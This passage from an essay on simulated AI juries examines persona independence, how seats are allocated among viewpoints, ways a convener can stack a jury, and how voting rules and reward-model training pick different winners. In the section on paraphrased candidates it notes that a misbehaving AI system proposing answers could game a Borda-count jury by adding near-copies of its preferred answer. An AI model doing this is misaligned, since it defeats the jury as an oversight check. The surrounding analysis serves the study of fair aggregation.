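| Scarinci and colleagues: seven models, three prompts each | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
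| Upravitelev and colleagues: 18 personas with a method | 0.39 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Upravitelev and colleagues: 13 lay personas | 0.46 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ji: three personas on GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The last column assumes that extra jurors would be as correlated as the existing ones. The tasks differ too much to rank the panels, but none of these panels would reach four effective votes with twelve jurors.

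Other studies varied personas without measuring error correlations. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave judges personas such as strict, lenient and safety-minded, and had them check answers against a reference. When the judges gave short verdicts, the accuracy of Phi-4, the best judge, varied by only 0.55 points across six personas, while that of Llama 3.1 8B varied by more than ten. These figures don't measure independence, because a judge can be equally accurate under two personas but make different mistakes. It is still reassuring that a persona barely changes a strong judge's accuracy when the judge is given the right answer.

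*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2024) attributed a gain of 3 to 4 points to personas at every jury size, including a jury of one. A jury of one has no other votes, so the personas must have helped in some way other than by making votes more independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to make one model's votes on competition maths problems less correlated by assigning each attempt a different reasoning strategy, and concluded that this doesn't work.

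### The case for panels, and choosing the judges

An earlier paper, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024), is more optimistic about panels. It proposed replacing one large judge with several smaller, diverse models, and Kohli reports that these panels beat single large judges across six datasets. Kohli sees no contradiction, because a panel can beat the average judge by reducing the effect of individual quirks and still lose to its best member.

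A panel can also beat its best member. Scarinci and colleagues' panel of 21 judges scored 95.2%, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. However, the comparison favours the panel, because the researchers accepted 88.9% of the reference labels without human review on the grounds that the panel's majority agreed with the data generator's label. When an expert checked 400 of those labels, 3.0% were wrong, which is about the size of the panel's lead.

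A developer can choose judges for each item instead of adding more. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of this called Jury-on-Demand. For each of ten models, a trained predictor uses features of the text, such as length, complexity and topic, to estimate how likely the model's score is to be close to a human expert's. The system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

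One task was to rate how well a set of documents supported an answer. Jury-on-Demand's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the experts', where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.58 for the average of all ten judges, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.65 for the best fixed weighting. Kohli's methods didn't look at the text, which may be why they recovered so little. The two studies used different tasks, though, so their results aren't directly comparable.

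Jury-on-Demand needs human scores to train on, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subject areas. It also selects judges for reliability rather than independence, so it may choose three good judges that make the same mistakes. Choosing judges from too little data is also risky. Upravitelev and colleagues used 200 items to search for the best eight of their personas, and that jury's accuracy fell from 82.0% in development to 70.5% on new stories, almost the same as a majority vote of all the personas.

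On a contested question, this kind of selection could also exclude a viewpoint. If the human scores came mostly from supporters of the DREAM Act, the predictor would give low reliability ratings to jurors who represent opponents.

### When there is no right answer

Error correlation can be measured only when a question has a right answer. A developer could correlate the jurors' votes instead, but a low correlation would no longer be a good sign. Twelve jurors who toss coins have uncorrelated votes, so the formula gives them the full 12 effective votes. If two blocs of six always vote against each other, the average correlation is −0.09 and the formula divides by zero, because the vote is always six to six and the average vote has no variance.

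Upravitelev and colleagues found a mild version of this. Their feminist literary critic was the least accurate persona, at 63.6%, but they note that it may have given valid readings that the benchmark's answers left out.

Jurors who represent people should agree with one another about as often as those people do. If two Republicans usually take the same side on immigration, their jurors should too, and prompting those jurors to disagree more would make the jury less faithful. The right benchmark is how often real people in the same seats agree when they judge the same debates.

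Simulated people's answers often vary in fewer ways than real people's. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in a European survey and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions. The real answers varied along nearly ten separate dimensions, while the simulated answers varied along about five. The models seemed to apply a simple rule to a few of each person's attributes. Jurors built this way would probably split into the same groups on question after question, while real people would form more varied coalitions.

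Matching the overall results doesn't rule this out. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) explains that a simulated population can reproduce the share of each answer to every question and still consist of simulated people whose combinations of answers no real respondent gave. The paper's benchmark is a second sample of real people, since a good simulation should resemble the population about as closely as another real sample would.

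Kohli also compared the nine models' votes with the full spread of human labels, without treating any label as correct. About 19% of the votes would have had to change to match the human split on the items people agreed about most, and 35% on the items they agreed about least. Chance accounts for part of that mismatch, since even nine randomly chosen people would typically be off by about 18% on an item that divides the public 50–30–20. The remaining gap suggests that the panel is least representative on the most contested items.

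The Kish formula becomes useful again if an error means that a juror's vote differs from that of the person it represents. A vote can be wrong in this sense even when the question has no right answer, and these errors should be as independent as possible. If a model's own leaning pushes all twelve jurors towards yes, adding a thirteenth won't correct it. In Gordon and colleagues' jury learning study, averaging ten jurors cut the typical error from 0.61 to 0.27 points, about as much as averaging five independent jurors would ((0.61/0.27)² ≈ 5.1). This figure is rough because the two errors come from different sets of comments, and personas prompted on a single model may do worse.

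## Which viewpoints get seats

A jury can give an unfair verdict even if its simulated jurors are faithful to their viewpoints and independent of one another, because the choice of viewpoints may itself be unfair. For a jury on DACA, someone has to decide how many seats go to supporters of the DREAM Act, whether young immigrants get extra seats, and whether people who object to immigrants' ethnicity get any.

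### Five ways to divide twelve seats

Suppose the public holds four views on the act. Half support it because a child isn't responsible for a parent's decision. A quarter oppose it because it would reward a breach of immigration law, and a sixth because they fear competition for low-paid jobs. The remaining twelfth oppose it because they want to preserve the country's ethnic majority. These shares are invented, and the table assumes no juror changes sides during the debate. Where the table reserves four seats, it divides the other eight by population share.

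| Basis for the seats | Fairness to children | Rule of law | Wages | Ethnic majority | Experts | Yes–no vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6–6 |
| Equal seats for each view | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3–9 |
| Four reserved for young immigrants | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8–4 |
| Four reserved for low-paid workers | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4–8 |
| Four reserved for experts | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4–4 before the experts vote |
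| Reasonable views only | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7–5 |

The case for allocating seats by population share is that nobody elected the jurors or agreed to obey them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne argues that annotators in this position can claim authority over other people only if they are a random or representative sample of those people. But under majority rule, a small group can lose every time. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept a defeat if they sometimes win on other issues. A minority that loses the vote on one harassing comment after another has less reason to accept the results. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters discusses proportional rules for a series of decisions. Such a rule could let a group with 30% of the seats decide roughly 30% of the cases.

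The developer also has to choose which population the jury should match. A jury matched to US voters would include no young immigrants with DACA status, because they can't vote, even though the decision affects them more than almost anyone.

Equal seats make sense when the jury is looking for possible harms, since a wide range of jurors then matters more than correct proportions. But when the jury votes, the result depends on how finely the convener divides each side. The opponents have nine seats in the table only because they have three different reasons. If the convener divided the supporters into people who care about fairness, families and economic growth, each of the six views would get two seats and the vote would be 6–6.

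One of Freedman's simulated juries, with equal numbers of jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, shows another risk. On gender equality and marriage, two of the four voting rules picked the 16th-century jury's favourite answer most often. Freedman used this mix as a demonstration and didn't recommend it for real decisions.

One reason to give extra seats to the people affected is that they may notice harms that outsiders miss. Another is the long-standing democratic principle that anyone bound by a decision should have a say in it. But young immigrants and low-paid workers both have a stake in the DREAM Act, and the table shows that a convener can decide the outcome by choosing which stake counts. The best response is to reserve seats for every group with a serious stake. Giving each of these groups two seats would bring the vote back to 6–6.

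Seats for experts are easy to defend when the question is one of knowledge, such as whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine. An economist may know how DACA affects wages, but has no special authority on how much wages should count against a child's interests. The convener could let experts settle the factual questions and then leave the vote to the other jurors. Simulated experts are also less useful than real ones, because telling a model that it is an economist doesn't give it new data.

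Removing the ethnic-majority view from the jury turns a tie into a win for the act, so the exclusion needs a justification, even if many people would welcome it. The Overton window can't justify it, because societies have often been wrong about which views are acceptable. A jury chosen that way in 1800 would probably have had no seat for anyone who thought women should vote.

A convener can make the choice less personal by comparing the seated views, *M*, with the views *H* that people actually support or regard as defensible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures for the viewpoints in a model's answer, which work for seats too:

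*coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|*

*validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|*

If all four views belong to *H*, the jury without the ethnic-majority view has a validity of 1 and a coverage of 0.75. Low coverage means the jury is missing a view, and low validity means it includes one that nobody holds. Neither measures whether a view held by a twelfth of the public is reasonable, so a convener who excludes that view is making a moral judgment and should say so.

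### Justified representation

Choosing a jury resembles electing a committee, and the theory of committee elections has a minimum standard for fairness. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) defines this standard for *n* people who each approve of some candidates for a committee with *k* seats. A group of *n/k* people is large enough to deserve one seat. If all the members of such a group approve of the same candidate, the committee must include someone whom at least one of them approves of.

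Suppose 12 people elect a committee of three, so that any four who agree on a candidate deserve a seat. Seven approve of A, B and C, four approve only of D, and one approves only of E. Electing the three most popular candidates, A, B and C, would leave D's four supporters with nobody. Replacing C with D solves the problem. E has only one supporter, which is too few to claim a seat.

This guarantee, called justified representation, is weak. A committee of A, D and E would also satisfy it, even though it gives seven people one seat between them and E's only supporter another. *Beyond Lower Quota* (2026) adds an upper limit. Seven of the 12 people are entitled to 1.75 of the three seats, which rounds up to two, so a committee of A, B and C gives them too many.

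Sometimes no committee can stay within the upper limit. In the paper's example, three voters fill six seats, and each is entitled to two. The third voter approves of only one candidate, so one of the others must get three. A jury has the same problem when the data contains too few people of the kind a seat requires.

On a jury of 12, the threshold for justified representation is a twelfth of the population. The ethnic-majority group in the example just reaches it, so it would be entitled to a seat if any candidate juror shared its view. But a convener could remove all such candidates beforehand and still pass the test. People with DACA status make up far less than a twelfth of the US population, so the test doesn't guarantee them a seat. The test also protects people who agree with one another, so a demographic group whose members have no candidate in common has no claim, however large it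 is.

Freedman suggests using justified representation to select AI jurors, citing *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025). But Freedman's own juries were drawn at random, with fixed numbers of jurors from each period. *Question the Questions* studies deliberative polls, not AI juries. In these polls, randomly selected citizens discuss a policy and put questions to experts. There is time for only a few questions, so a moderator has to choose.

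To check whether the chosen questions represented everyone, De and colleagues estimated how well a question served each participant from how similar it was to the one that participant had proposed. They then looked for the largest group with a shared complaint, meaning that one missing question would have served every member better than the chosen questions served any of them. If that group has *c* members, its size relative to the threshold is

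*α = c / (n/k)*

and a value above 1 means that the list fails. The moderators' lists failed in six of 12 panels. In the worst case, 293 people shared 11 questions, so 27 people were enough to deserve one, but a group of about 60 had a shared complaint.

An optimisation program that chose from the participants' own questions passed every time. Lists written by GPT-4o had an average *α* below 1 in nine panels, and the best of 100 such lists always passed. De and colleagues say all the algorithmic methods did better than the moderators, but in their figures the moderators did better than the average GPT-4o list in two panels. The researchers also inferred what served the participants from the wording of the questions, without asking them.

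A developer could adapt this audit to a jury by replacing the questions with candidate jurors and measuring how often each juror votes the same way as a given person. The votes used for comparison would have to come from real people. If the same language model simulated both the jurors and the public, it could stereotype a group in both roles, and the audit would not reveal the problem.

### Party, religion or moral outlook

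Suppose 56 of a platform's 100 users support the DREAM Act. These supporters include 49 of the 70 Democrats and 7 of the 30 Republicans. They also include 40 of the 80 religious users and 16 of the 20 non-religious users. If the developer gives each group seats in proportion to its size and fills them with real users drawn at random from that group, expected support on the jury is 56% whether users are grouped by party or by religion. If every group gets equal seats, grouping by party gives an expected majority against the act, with 47% support, while grouping by religion gives an expected majority for it, with 65%.

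When jurors are prompted personas, the traits used to divide people into groups can affect the votes even if each group gets a proportional share of seats. A juror described only as a Republican will tend to vote as the model predicts Republicans would, while the same person described as a Catholic nurse might vote differently.

Moral outlook can change the verdict even more. On gender equality, Freedman's simulated juries from the three centuries picked three different answers, and each jury kept its favourite under all four voting rules. The jurors' moral weights were written by hand, so this shows that a jury's composition can change the verdict, but not how often it does. As with value profiles, the number of seats given to each outlook can nearly determine the votes.

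However the developer divides the population, a jury can leave out small groups defined by a combination of traits. Three political groups, two genders and four racial groups make 24 combinations, twice the number of seats on a jury of 12. A jury can have the right number of women and the right number of Black jurors without including any Black women. A group that makes up 5% of the population is absent from 54% of randomly drawn juries of 12 (0.95¹²), but from only 0.6% of juries of 100.

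It is easy to simulate a larger jury, but the extra jurors need to be based on real data. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* advises anyone using survey data to check how many people each subgroup contains and which intersections of subgroups the data covers. A prompt can describe any intersection, even one with no data. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) tested four models in studies with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models misrepresented groups and understated the variety within them. The paper also warns that prompting by identity can treat a group as if it had a fixed essence.

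### Should a false belief have a seat?

Some people who oppose DACA think it grants citizenship, which it doesn't. If 20% of the public believes this, should 20% of the jurors believe it too?

The argument for seating people with false beliefs is that they are members of the public and the policy binds them too. If false beliefs disqualified people, the convener would decide which beliefs were false and could use this to remove opponents. Excluding people for a mistake would also discard their other reasons. Someone who is wrong about citizenship may still have a sincere view about rewarding people who break the law.

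On the other side, a juror who votes based on this mistake is judging a different policy from the one before the jury. Reserving seats for the mistaken belief would also protect it from correction, because a juror who accepted the evidence would no longer fit the seat's description. Giving every view the same number of seats makes this worse, because a rare mistake could get as many seats as a common, well-informed opinion.

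Coyne considers whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Although the winner is a matter of fact, Coyne recommends democratic input because a refusal raises questions of legitimacy. That seems reasonable for deciding whether the chatbot should answer, but it would be a bad way to decide which candidate the chatbot names, because public input can't change who won.

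The best compromise is to seat a simulated juror who holds a mistaken belief, then correct the belief. The juror can vote once before reading the correction and once after, and the convener can publish both votes. If the verdict changes, it depended on the error. This works only if the simulated juror responds to corrections roughly as the person it represents would.

### Who chooses, and how to stack a jury

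A developer can reasonably decide a chatbot's tone, but Coyne thinks political controversies call for binding input from the community. Users could choose their own juries for private advice, but when a verdict affects other people, they would be choosing their own judge. The moderators who composed juries for Gordon and colleagues knew online communities well, but they were also unelected. A randomly selected group of citizens could choose the jury's composition before the debate, as long as the developer accepted the result.

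Gordon and colleagues defend jury learning as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". A dishonest convener has several ways to stack a jury:

- divide favoured views into several groups and give each group equal seats
- write thoughtful personas for one side and crude ones for the other
- remove dissenters as unreliable
- draw several juries and publish only the one with the desired verdict

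The last method is very effective. If 60% of the public opposes the DREAM Act, a majority of a random jury of 12 will support it 16% of the time. A convener who draws ten such juries has an 82% chance of getting at least one with a majority in favor (1 − 0.842¹⁰).

To expose this, the convener would have to commit to the composition and the random draw before seeing any votes. The published record should include the pool of candidates, the full persona prompts, the model version and every jury drawn. It should also give the verdict under other reasonable compositions, such as those in the table, so readers can see whether the choice of principle decided the outcome. These disclosures might not reveal that the model caricatures one group, because the prompts could look fair.

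Freedman warns that an appearance of democratic legitimacy could hide unrepresentative outcomes. Coyne describes a related danger, "responsibility laundering", in which a company keeps control of a decision but claims that independent people made it. A developer does this by choosing the seats, the prompts and the voting rule, then announcing that "the jury decided".

### Represented without being asked

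*The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) reviews proposals to replace human participants in research and AI development with language models. Supporters argue that models are faster and cheaper (by one estimate, about thirty times cheaper than online workers), can simulate groups that are hard to recruit, and spare people from harmful material. These advantages matter for a jury that has to read thousands of abusive comments.

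Better systems might overcome the paper's practical objections, such as that models invent facts or fall behind changing attitudes. Its objection about inclusion would apply even to a perfectly accurate simulation. People who take part in a process can withhold their data, object, resist or leave. A simulation of them does none of this on their behalf, so control passes to the developer. The paper calls it ironic to simulate marginalised communities as a remedy for their exclusion.

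Human panels aren't perfectly representative either. In *How representative is it really?*, Redman responds to critics who say that panels of randomly selected citizens are too small, lose people who decline to take part, and miss some combinations of traits. But a real panel member can complain about the process or refuse to sign the report.

A more persuasive reply is that nobody could assemble a human jury for every comment on a large platform. The realistic alternative is often a single model, which gives the people affected even less influence. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that models can complement human participants but can't replace them. A simulated jury could sort routine comments and send close or disputed cases to people.

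That reply is much weaker for a policy such as the DREAM Act, where there is time to ask real people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which used survey data from a South Korean public deliberation on two nuclear reactors, argues against letting simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes a way to give people control over the AI agents that represent them. Each person writes their own input, an agent represents them when they are away, and they can inspect and correct what it said. Jurors fitted to identifiable people could work this way if the developer told those people about their jurors and let them withdraw. A persona described only as "a young immigrant with DACA status" doesn't represent a specific person, so no specific person has the right to correct it. The convener could at least show the persona's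 votes and reasons to people with DACA status and let them remove it from the jury.

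## How voting rules choose different winners from the same ballots

After the jury hears the debate and votes, a voting rule turns its ballots into a verdict. When there are three or more possible answers, reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same ballots.

### Twelve jurors and three answers

Suppose the DACA jury has to choose among three policies. Answer A is to end the programme and replace it with nothing, B is to keep its temporary protection from deportation, and C is to pass the DREAM Act. The jurors rank them like this:

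- five jurors rank A first, B second and C last
- four jurors rank C first, B second and A last
- three jurors rank B first, C second and A last

Plurality elects the answer with the most first choices, which is A.

The Borda count scores each answer by its place on every ballot. With three answers, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place none. B gets 5 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 15 points, so it wins.

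Instant-runoff removes the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to each juror's next choice, repeating until one answer has a majority. B is eliminated first, and its three jurors all prefer C to A, so C wins seven to five.

Copeland's method compares the answers in pairs and elects the one that wins the most comparisons. B beats A seven to five and C eight to four, so B wins.

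| Rule | Count | Winner | Winner if one seat moves from C's supporters to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 5, C 4, B 3 | A | A |
| Borda count | B 15, C 11, A 10 | B | B |
| Instant-runoff | B goes out, then C 7, A 5 | C | B |
| Copeland | B wins two contests, C one, A none | B | B |

The last column replaces a juror who ranks C, B, A with one who ranks B, C, A. C then has only three first choices and is eliminated before B. The jurors who ranked C first all prefer B to A, so B wins the runoff by seven to five. The two jurors differ only in how they order B and C, yet replacing one with the other changes which policy wins under instant-runoff.

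How fragile a verdict looks therefore depends on the voting rule as well as the jury. Gordon and colleagues look for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a decision. In this example, changing one seat can reverse the verdict under plurality or instant-runoff, but not under Borda or Copeland.

Each of these results has a drawback. Plurality elects A even though seven of the 12 jurors rank it last. Instant-runoff eliminates B, which would beat each of the other answers head to head (a Condorcet winner). The Borda count elects B, which only three jurors rank first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voting theory applied to AI training, describes the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. Critics usually complain that it rewards bland answers.

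Borda and Copeland can disagree too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate C beats every rival head-to-head. B loses only to C, by 11 to 10, and beats another candidate 21 to 0. Copeland's method elects C because it counts only contests won and lost, while the Borda count elects B because it adds up the votes each candidate receives across all contests.

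Jurors could also approve as many answers as they like. In the DACA example, A wins with five approvals if each juror approves only a first choice, but B wins with 12 if each approves two answers. The rankings alone don't determine which answer wins, because they don't show how many answers each juror finds acceptable. With prompted jurors, the developer's definition of "acceptable" could decide the winner.

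### Two answers leave only majority rule

Most AI debates have two sides, and these four rules always agree when there are only two answers. Plurality counts first choices. The Borda count produces the same totals because it gives one point for a first place and none for a second. Unless there is a tie, one answer already has a majority, so instant-runoff eliminates nothing. Copeland's method has only one pair of answers to compare.

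There is a good argument for majority rule, which these voting rules all reduce to when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. A designer who wants a different result from the same two-sided debate has to give up one of these conditions or ask each juror for more than a choice between the two sides.

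Suppose seven jurors favour answer X and five favour Y. If the rule requires a two-thirds majority, X needs eight votes and fails, so the outcome depends on the designer's chosen default. A high threshold protects minorities but also lets them block decisions, and under a unanimity rule a single juror can block any decision. If each of Y's supporters has a weight of 1.5, perhaps because the decision affects them most, Y wins by 7.5 to 7. A rule can also require support from several groups, as bridging scores do.

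The remaining option is to count how strongly jurors feel. Say the seven each score X at 6 and Y at 5, while the five each score X at 3 and Y at 7. X wins by majority and by median score, 6 to 5. Y wins by mean score, 5.83 to 4.75, because five leads of four points outweigh seven leads of one point. With more answers, all three methods can produce different winners. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, this happens with just five voters grading three candidates, using one-on-one majorities.

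*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a case in which it seems right to count how strongly people hold their preferences. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on the preferences of its customers, most of whom are well off. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information only slightly annoys them, but a poorer student may need it to find out how to afford college. If including it makes 80% of users worse off by one point and the other 20% better off by ten, users gain 1.2 points on average, but the majority votes to leave it out.

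The same reasoning can favour fanatics. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For example, a juror would get extra influence over the DACA verdict for caring intensely about keeping a country's ethnic majority.

### When is one juror's point worth another's?

Averaging scores assumes that a point means the same thing from every juror. In the example, each of Y's supporters scores Y four points above X. Y should win on average if each of those leads is worth more than 1.4 points (7/5) on the other jurors' scale. But if Y's supporters tend to give extreme scores, and their four points mean what one point means from the others, X should win.

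Prompted personas could easily differ in this way. A model told that it is a passionate activist might give extreme scores because that fits its stereotype of activists, whether or not a real activist would feel more strongly about the question than other people do.

Fitted reward models have a less obvious version of the problem. Training uses only the differences between scores, and Freedman points out that the size of a juror's weights reflects how consistently the person chose. Someone who always picks the same kind of answer gets large weights and large score gaps, even if they care little about the subject. Freedman's fitting procedure also pulls weights towards zero, more strongly for people with fewer comparisons. In an average, jurors fitted from little data would have less influence for no good reason. Freedman avoids this by using only the jurors' rankings.

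When there are only two answers, stretching every juror's scores to the same range gives the same result as majority rule, because each juror's favourite gets 1 and the other answer gets 0. A developer could instead have every juror score a common set of questions and adjust for how widely each juror's scores spread. This assumes that all jurors care equally about those questions on average, which is debatable, but at least other people can see the assumption and object to it.

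Another approach is to make strong votes expensive. In quadratic voting, *v* votes cost *v²*, so five votes cost 25 times as much as one. The original proposal uses money, which favours the rich, but a developer could give each juror the same number of credits to spend over a series of debates. A juror who spent heavily on DACA would have less to spend on the next question. It is unclear whether a simulated juror would save its credits for the questions its real counterpart cares about.

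### Four rules, four synthetic juries

Freedman used the simulated juries from three centuries to test how often the choice of voting rule changes the winner. Each century had a jury of 30 low-rank jurors, and a mixed jury had ten from each century. The jurors ranked ten answers to each of three questions, on women's rights, marriage and whether the state should punish witchcraft. Freedman drew each jury 200 times with new jurors and recorded which answer each rule elected most often.

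The four rules agreed on this usual winner in seven of the nine single-period cases, but in only one of the three cases with the mixed jury. On women's rights, plurality and instant-runoff usually elected an answer that said heaven had set men over women. Borda and Copeland usually elected one that would extend the vote by orderly steps to women who had earned it through war work. On marriage, plurality and instant-runoff usually elected an answer in which the husband rules his household as a king rules his realm, and Borda and Copeland elected one in which he has the final word but listens first. As in the DACA example, Borda and Copeland favoured the milder answer.

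Freedman takes this as a sign that the voting rule may matter more when jurors are diverse, but the results support that only weakly. The average correlation between jurors' rankings was between 0.01 and 0.06 in the mixed juries. It was almost as low (0.08 or 0.09) in the 20th-century juries, where all four rules agreed on every question. The only two disagreements between rules in single-period juries came from 21st-century juries, whose jurors' rankings were much more alike (0.40 and 0.49). A low average correlation is evidently not enough to predict that the rule will matter.

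Comparing usual winners also hides disagreements within individual draws. On women's rights, the Borda count elected the 20th-century juries' favourite answer 97% of the time, and plurality 67%. This case counts as agreement because both rules had the same usual winner, but they must have elected different answers in at least 30% of the draws.

The exact counts are weak evidence because they depend on Freedman's hand-written moral weights, on answers written by Claude Opus 5, and on ratings of those answers on the six moral foundations by two more copies of the model. According to the paper, a single-period jury's winner also "largely follows by construction". The experiment shows that the voting rule can decide the winner when a jury picks from a varied list of answers, but a dozen invented cases can't show how often that would happen with real people's values.

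### Paraphrases as candidates

A language model asked for ten answers often writes several that say nearly the same thing, which can affect the vote. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) uses the voting theorist Nicolaus Tideman's strict definition of clones, under which two answers are clones if no voter ranks a third answer between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone can't change which position wins.

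Under plurality voting, adding a paraphrase of an option can change the winner by splitting that option's votes. Suppose seven jurors prefer X to Y and five prefer Y. If someone adds X′, a paraphrase of X, four of the seven might put X first and three might put X′ first. Y then wins with five votes. Instant-runoff voting avoids this by eliminating X′ and passing its three votes to X.

The Borda count has the opposite problem, because adding a copy of an option can help that option win. Suppose again that seven jurors prefer X and five prefer Y, then add Y′, which everyone ranks just below Y. The seven now rank X, Y, Y′ and the five rank Y, Y′, X. Y wins with 17 points to X's 14, although a majority still prefers X to both Y and Y′. Copeland's method would elect X here, but copies can change its result in other cases.

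Whoever writes the list of answers therefore has some control over the verdict. Freedman hopes that a jury will limit a misbehaving AI system, because the system can only propose answers and the jury picks one. But under the Borda count, the system could make an answer win by adding slightly worse copies of it to the list.

For this reason Freedman prefers instant-runoff, and deliberately included near-copies among the ten answers to each question. But the near-copies turned out to be a poor test. For example, three answers on women's rights took the same religious position, and the raters gave them identical scores except that one also appealed somewhat to loyalty. Any juror who valued loyalty would rank that one above the other two, so most of the position's votes went to a single answer. The strongest answers from the traditional side on the other two questions had a similar advantage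 over their copies. This may be one reason plurality and instant-runoff had the same usual winner in all 12 cases.

Independence of clones also covers only answers that every juror ranks next to each other. If one paraphrase of X is longer and some jurors like long answers, they might rank Y between the two versions. The paraphrases are then no longer strict clones, and the guarantee for instant-runoff doesn't apply. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that exact copies are easy to merge and unlikely to occur among written answers, so it aims for robustness to approximate clones.

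The method Halpern and colleagues describe in their survey gives an answer less weight if other answers are very similar to it. Adding a near-copy then barely changes the learned scores, provided people are nearly indifferent between near-identical answers. That condition fails if every juror prefers the slightly longer version. In the Borda example, Y would still lead if Y and Y′ each had half the weight of X, because Y wins all 12 votes against its copy. The developer also has to decide how to measure how similar two answers are.

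### What no rule can do

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. With three or more options, no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking
- the collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two
- no single person's ranking always prevails

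Voting rules usually break the middle condition. In the DACA example, A leads B by five to three under plurality. Without C, B beats A by seven to five, although every juror still ranks A and B in the same order.

One reason voting rules disagree is that majority preferences can form a cycle. If four jurors rank A, B, C, four rank B, C, A and four rank C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by eight to four. This happens even though each juror's ranking is consistent. Halpern and colleagues discuss maximal lotteries, which pick the winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities. In this cycle, each answer gets a one-in-three chance. If one answer beats all the others, it wins for certain, and adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the result. The drawback is that chance may decide a close case, which would be hard to explain to someone whose comment a jury had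 removed.

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any voting rule that always picks one winner, allows at least three possible winners and has no dictator will sometimes reward a dishonest vote. For example, if the three jurors who rank B first had voted for C under plurality, they would have got their second choice instead of their last.

The person who supplies the comparisons used to fit a reward model may have a reason to vote tactically, even though the model does not. Tactical voting also affects scores. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's five-voter example, one voter changes which candidate has the highest mean score by raising a favourite's grade from 3 to 4 and lowering a rival's from 2 to 1.

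These theorems don't apply to two-sided debates, where majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions and nobody gains by voting for the side they oppose. Where they do apply, some rules can still be better than others, and a designer has to decide which failures would do the most harm. Sensitivity to paraphrases seems a worse fault than usual for a jury that picks from a machine-written list.

### The voting rule inside ordinary training

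A developer who trains one reward model on everybody's comparisons is using a voting rule, usually without knowing it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this training ranks answers by their Borda scores. Versions of the mathematics date to the early 20th century, but Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to people who disagree. Halpern and colleagues' survey gives a short proof.

Let *p(y, z)* be the share of people who prefer answer *y* to answer *z*. An answer's Borda score can be written as its average share of the vote against all the answers, counting the comparison with itself as a tie:

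*Borda(y) = average over z of p(y, z)*

Training adjusts each answer's reward *r(y)* until no small change would reduce the Bradley–Terry penalty. At that point, the model's average predicted share for each answer must equal the real one:

*average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y)*

Here *σ* converts a difference in reward into a probability. Every term on the left increases with *r(y)*, and the left side is the same function of *r(y)* for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Trained on the 12 DACA jurors, the model would rank B first, C second and A last, matching their Borda scores of 15, 11 and 10.

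The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give each answer any reward independently of the others. Real reward models have to use the same parameters for all answers. Halpern and colleagues recount a proof that, as a result, a simple kind of reward model can score one answer above another that everyone prefers. None of the four voting rules could elect an answer that every juror ranked below the same alternative, except through a tie.

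Small decisions about how to record data also change the voting rule. Many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair, and training on those labels follows Copeland's method instead of the Borda count. In the example with 21 voters, this would favour C instead of B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons of the same kind can't, in general, reveal which answer would satisfy people most on average. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person can be enough, under some conditions, to tell an indifferent population from a divided one. Intuitively, an indifferent person will waver when asked about similar pairs, while someone with strong views will keep choosing the same way. A developer who fits each juror to several of one person's choices keeps this information, but pooling the data loses it.

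### The average group, the worst-off or the best-off

If group scores are comparable, a designer can combine them in ways that no count of votes can match. The average treats a gain to any group as equally valuable. Worst-off aggregation scores each answer by its least satisfied group, and best-off aggregation by its most satisfied group. With three groups and three answers, each method can pick a different winner:

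| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Worst-off | Best-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.63** | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | **0.5** | 0.6 |
| R | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.3 | **1.0** |

A single formula covers all three methods and everything between them. For *N* groups with rewards *r₁, …, r_N*, it is

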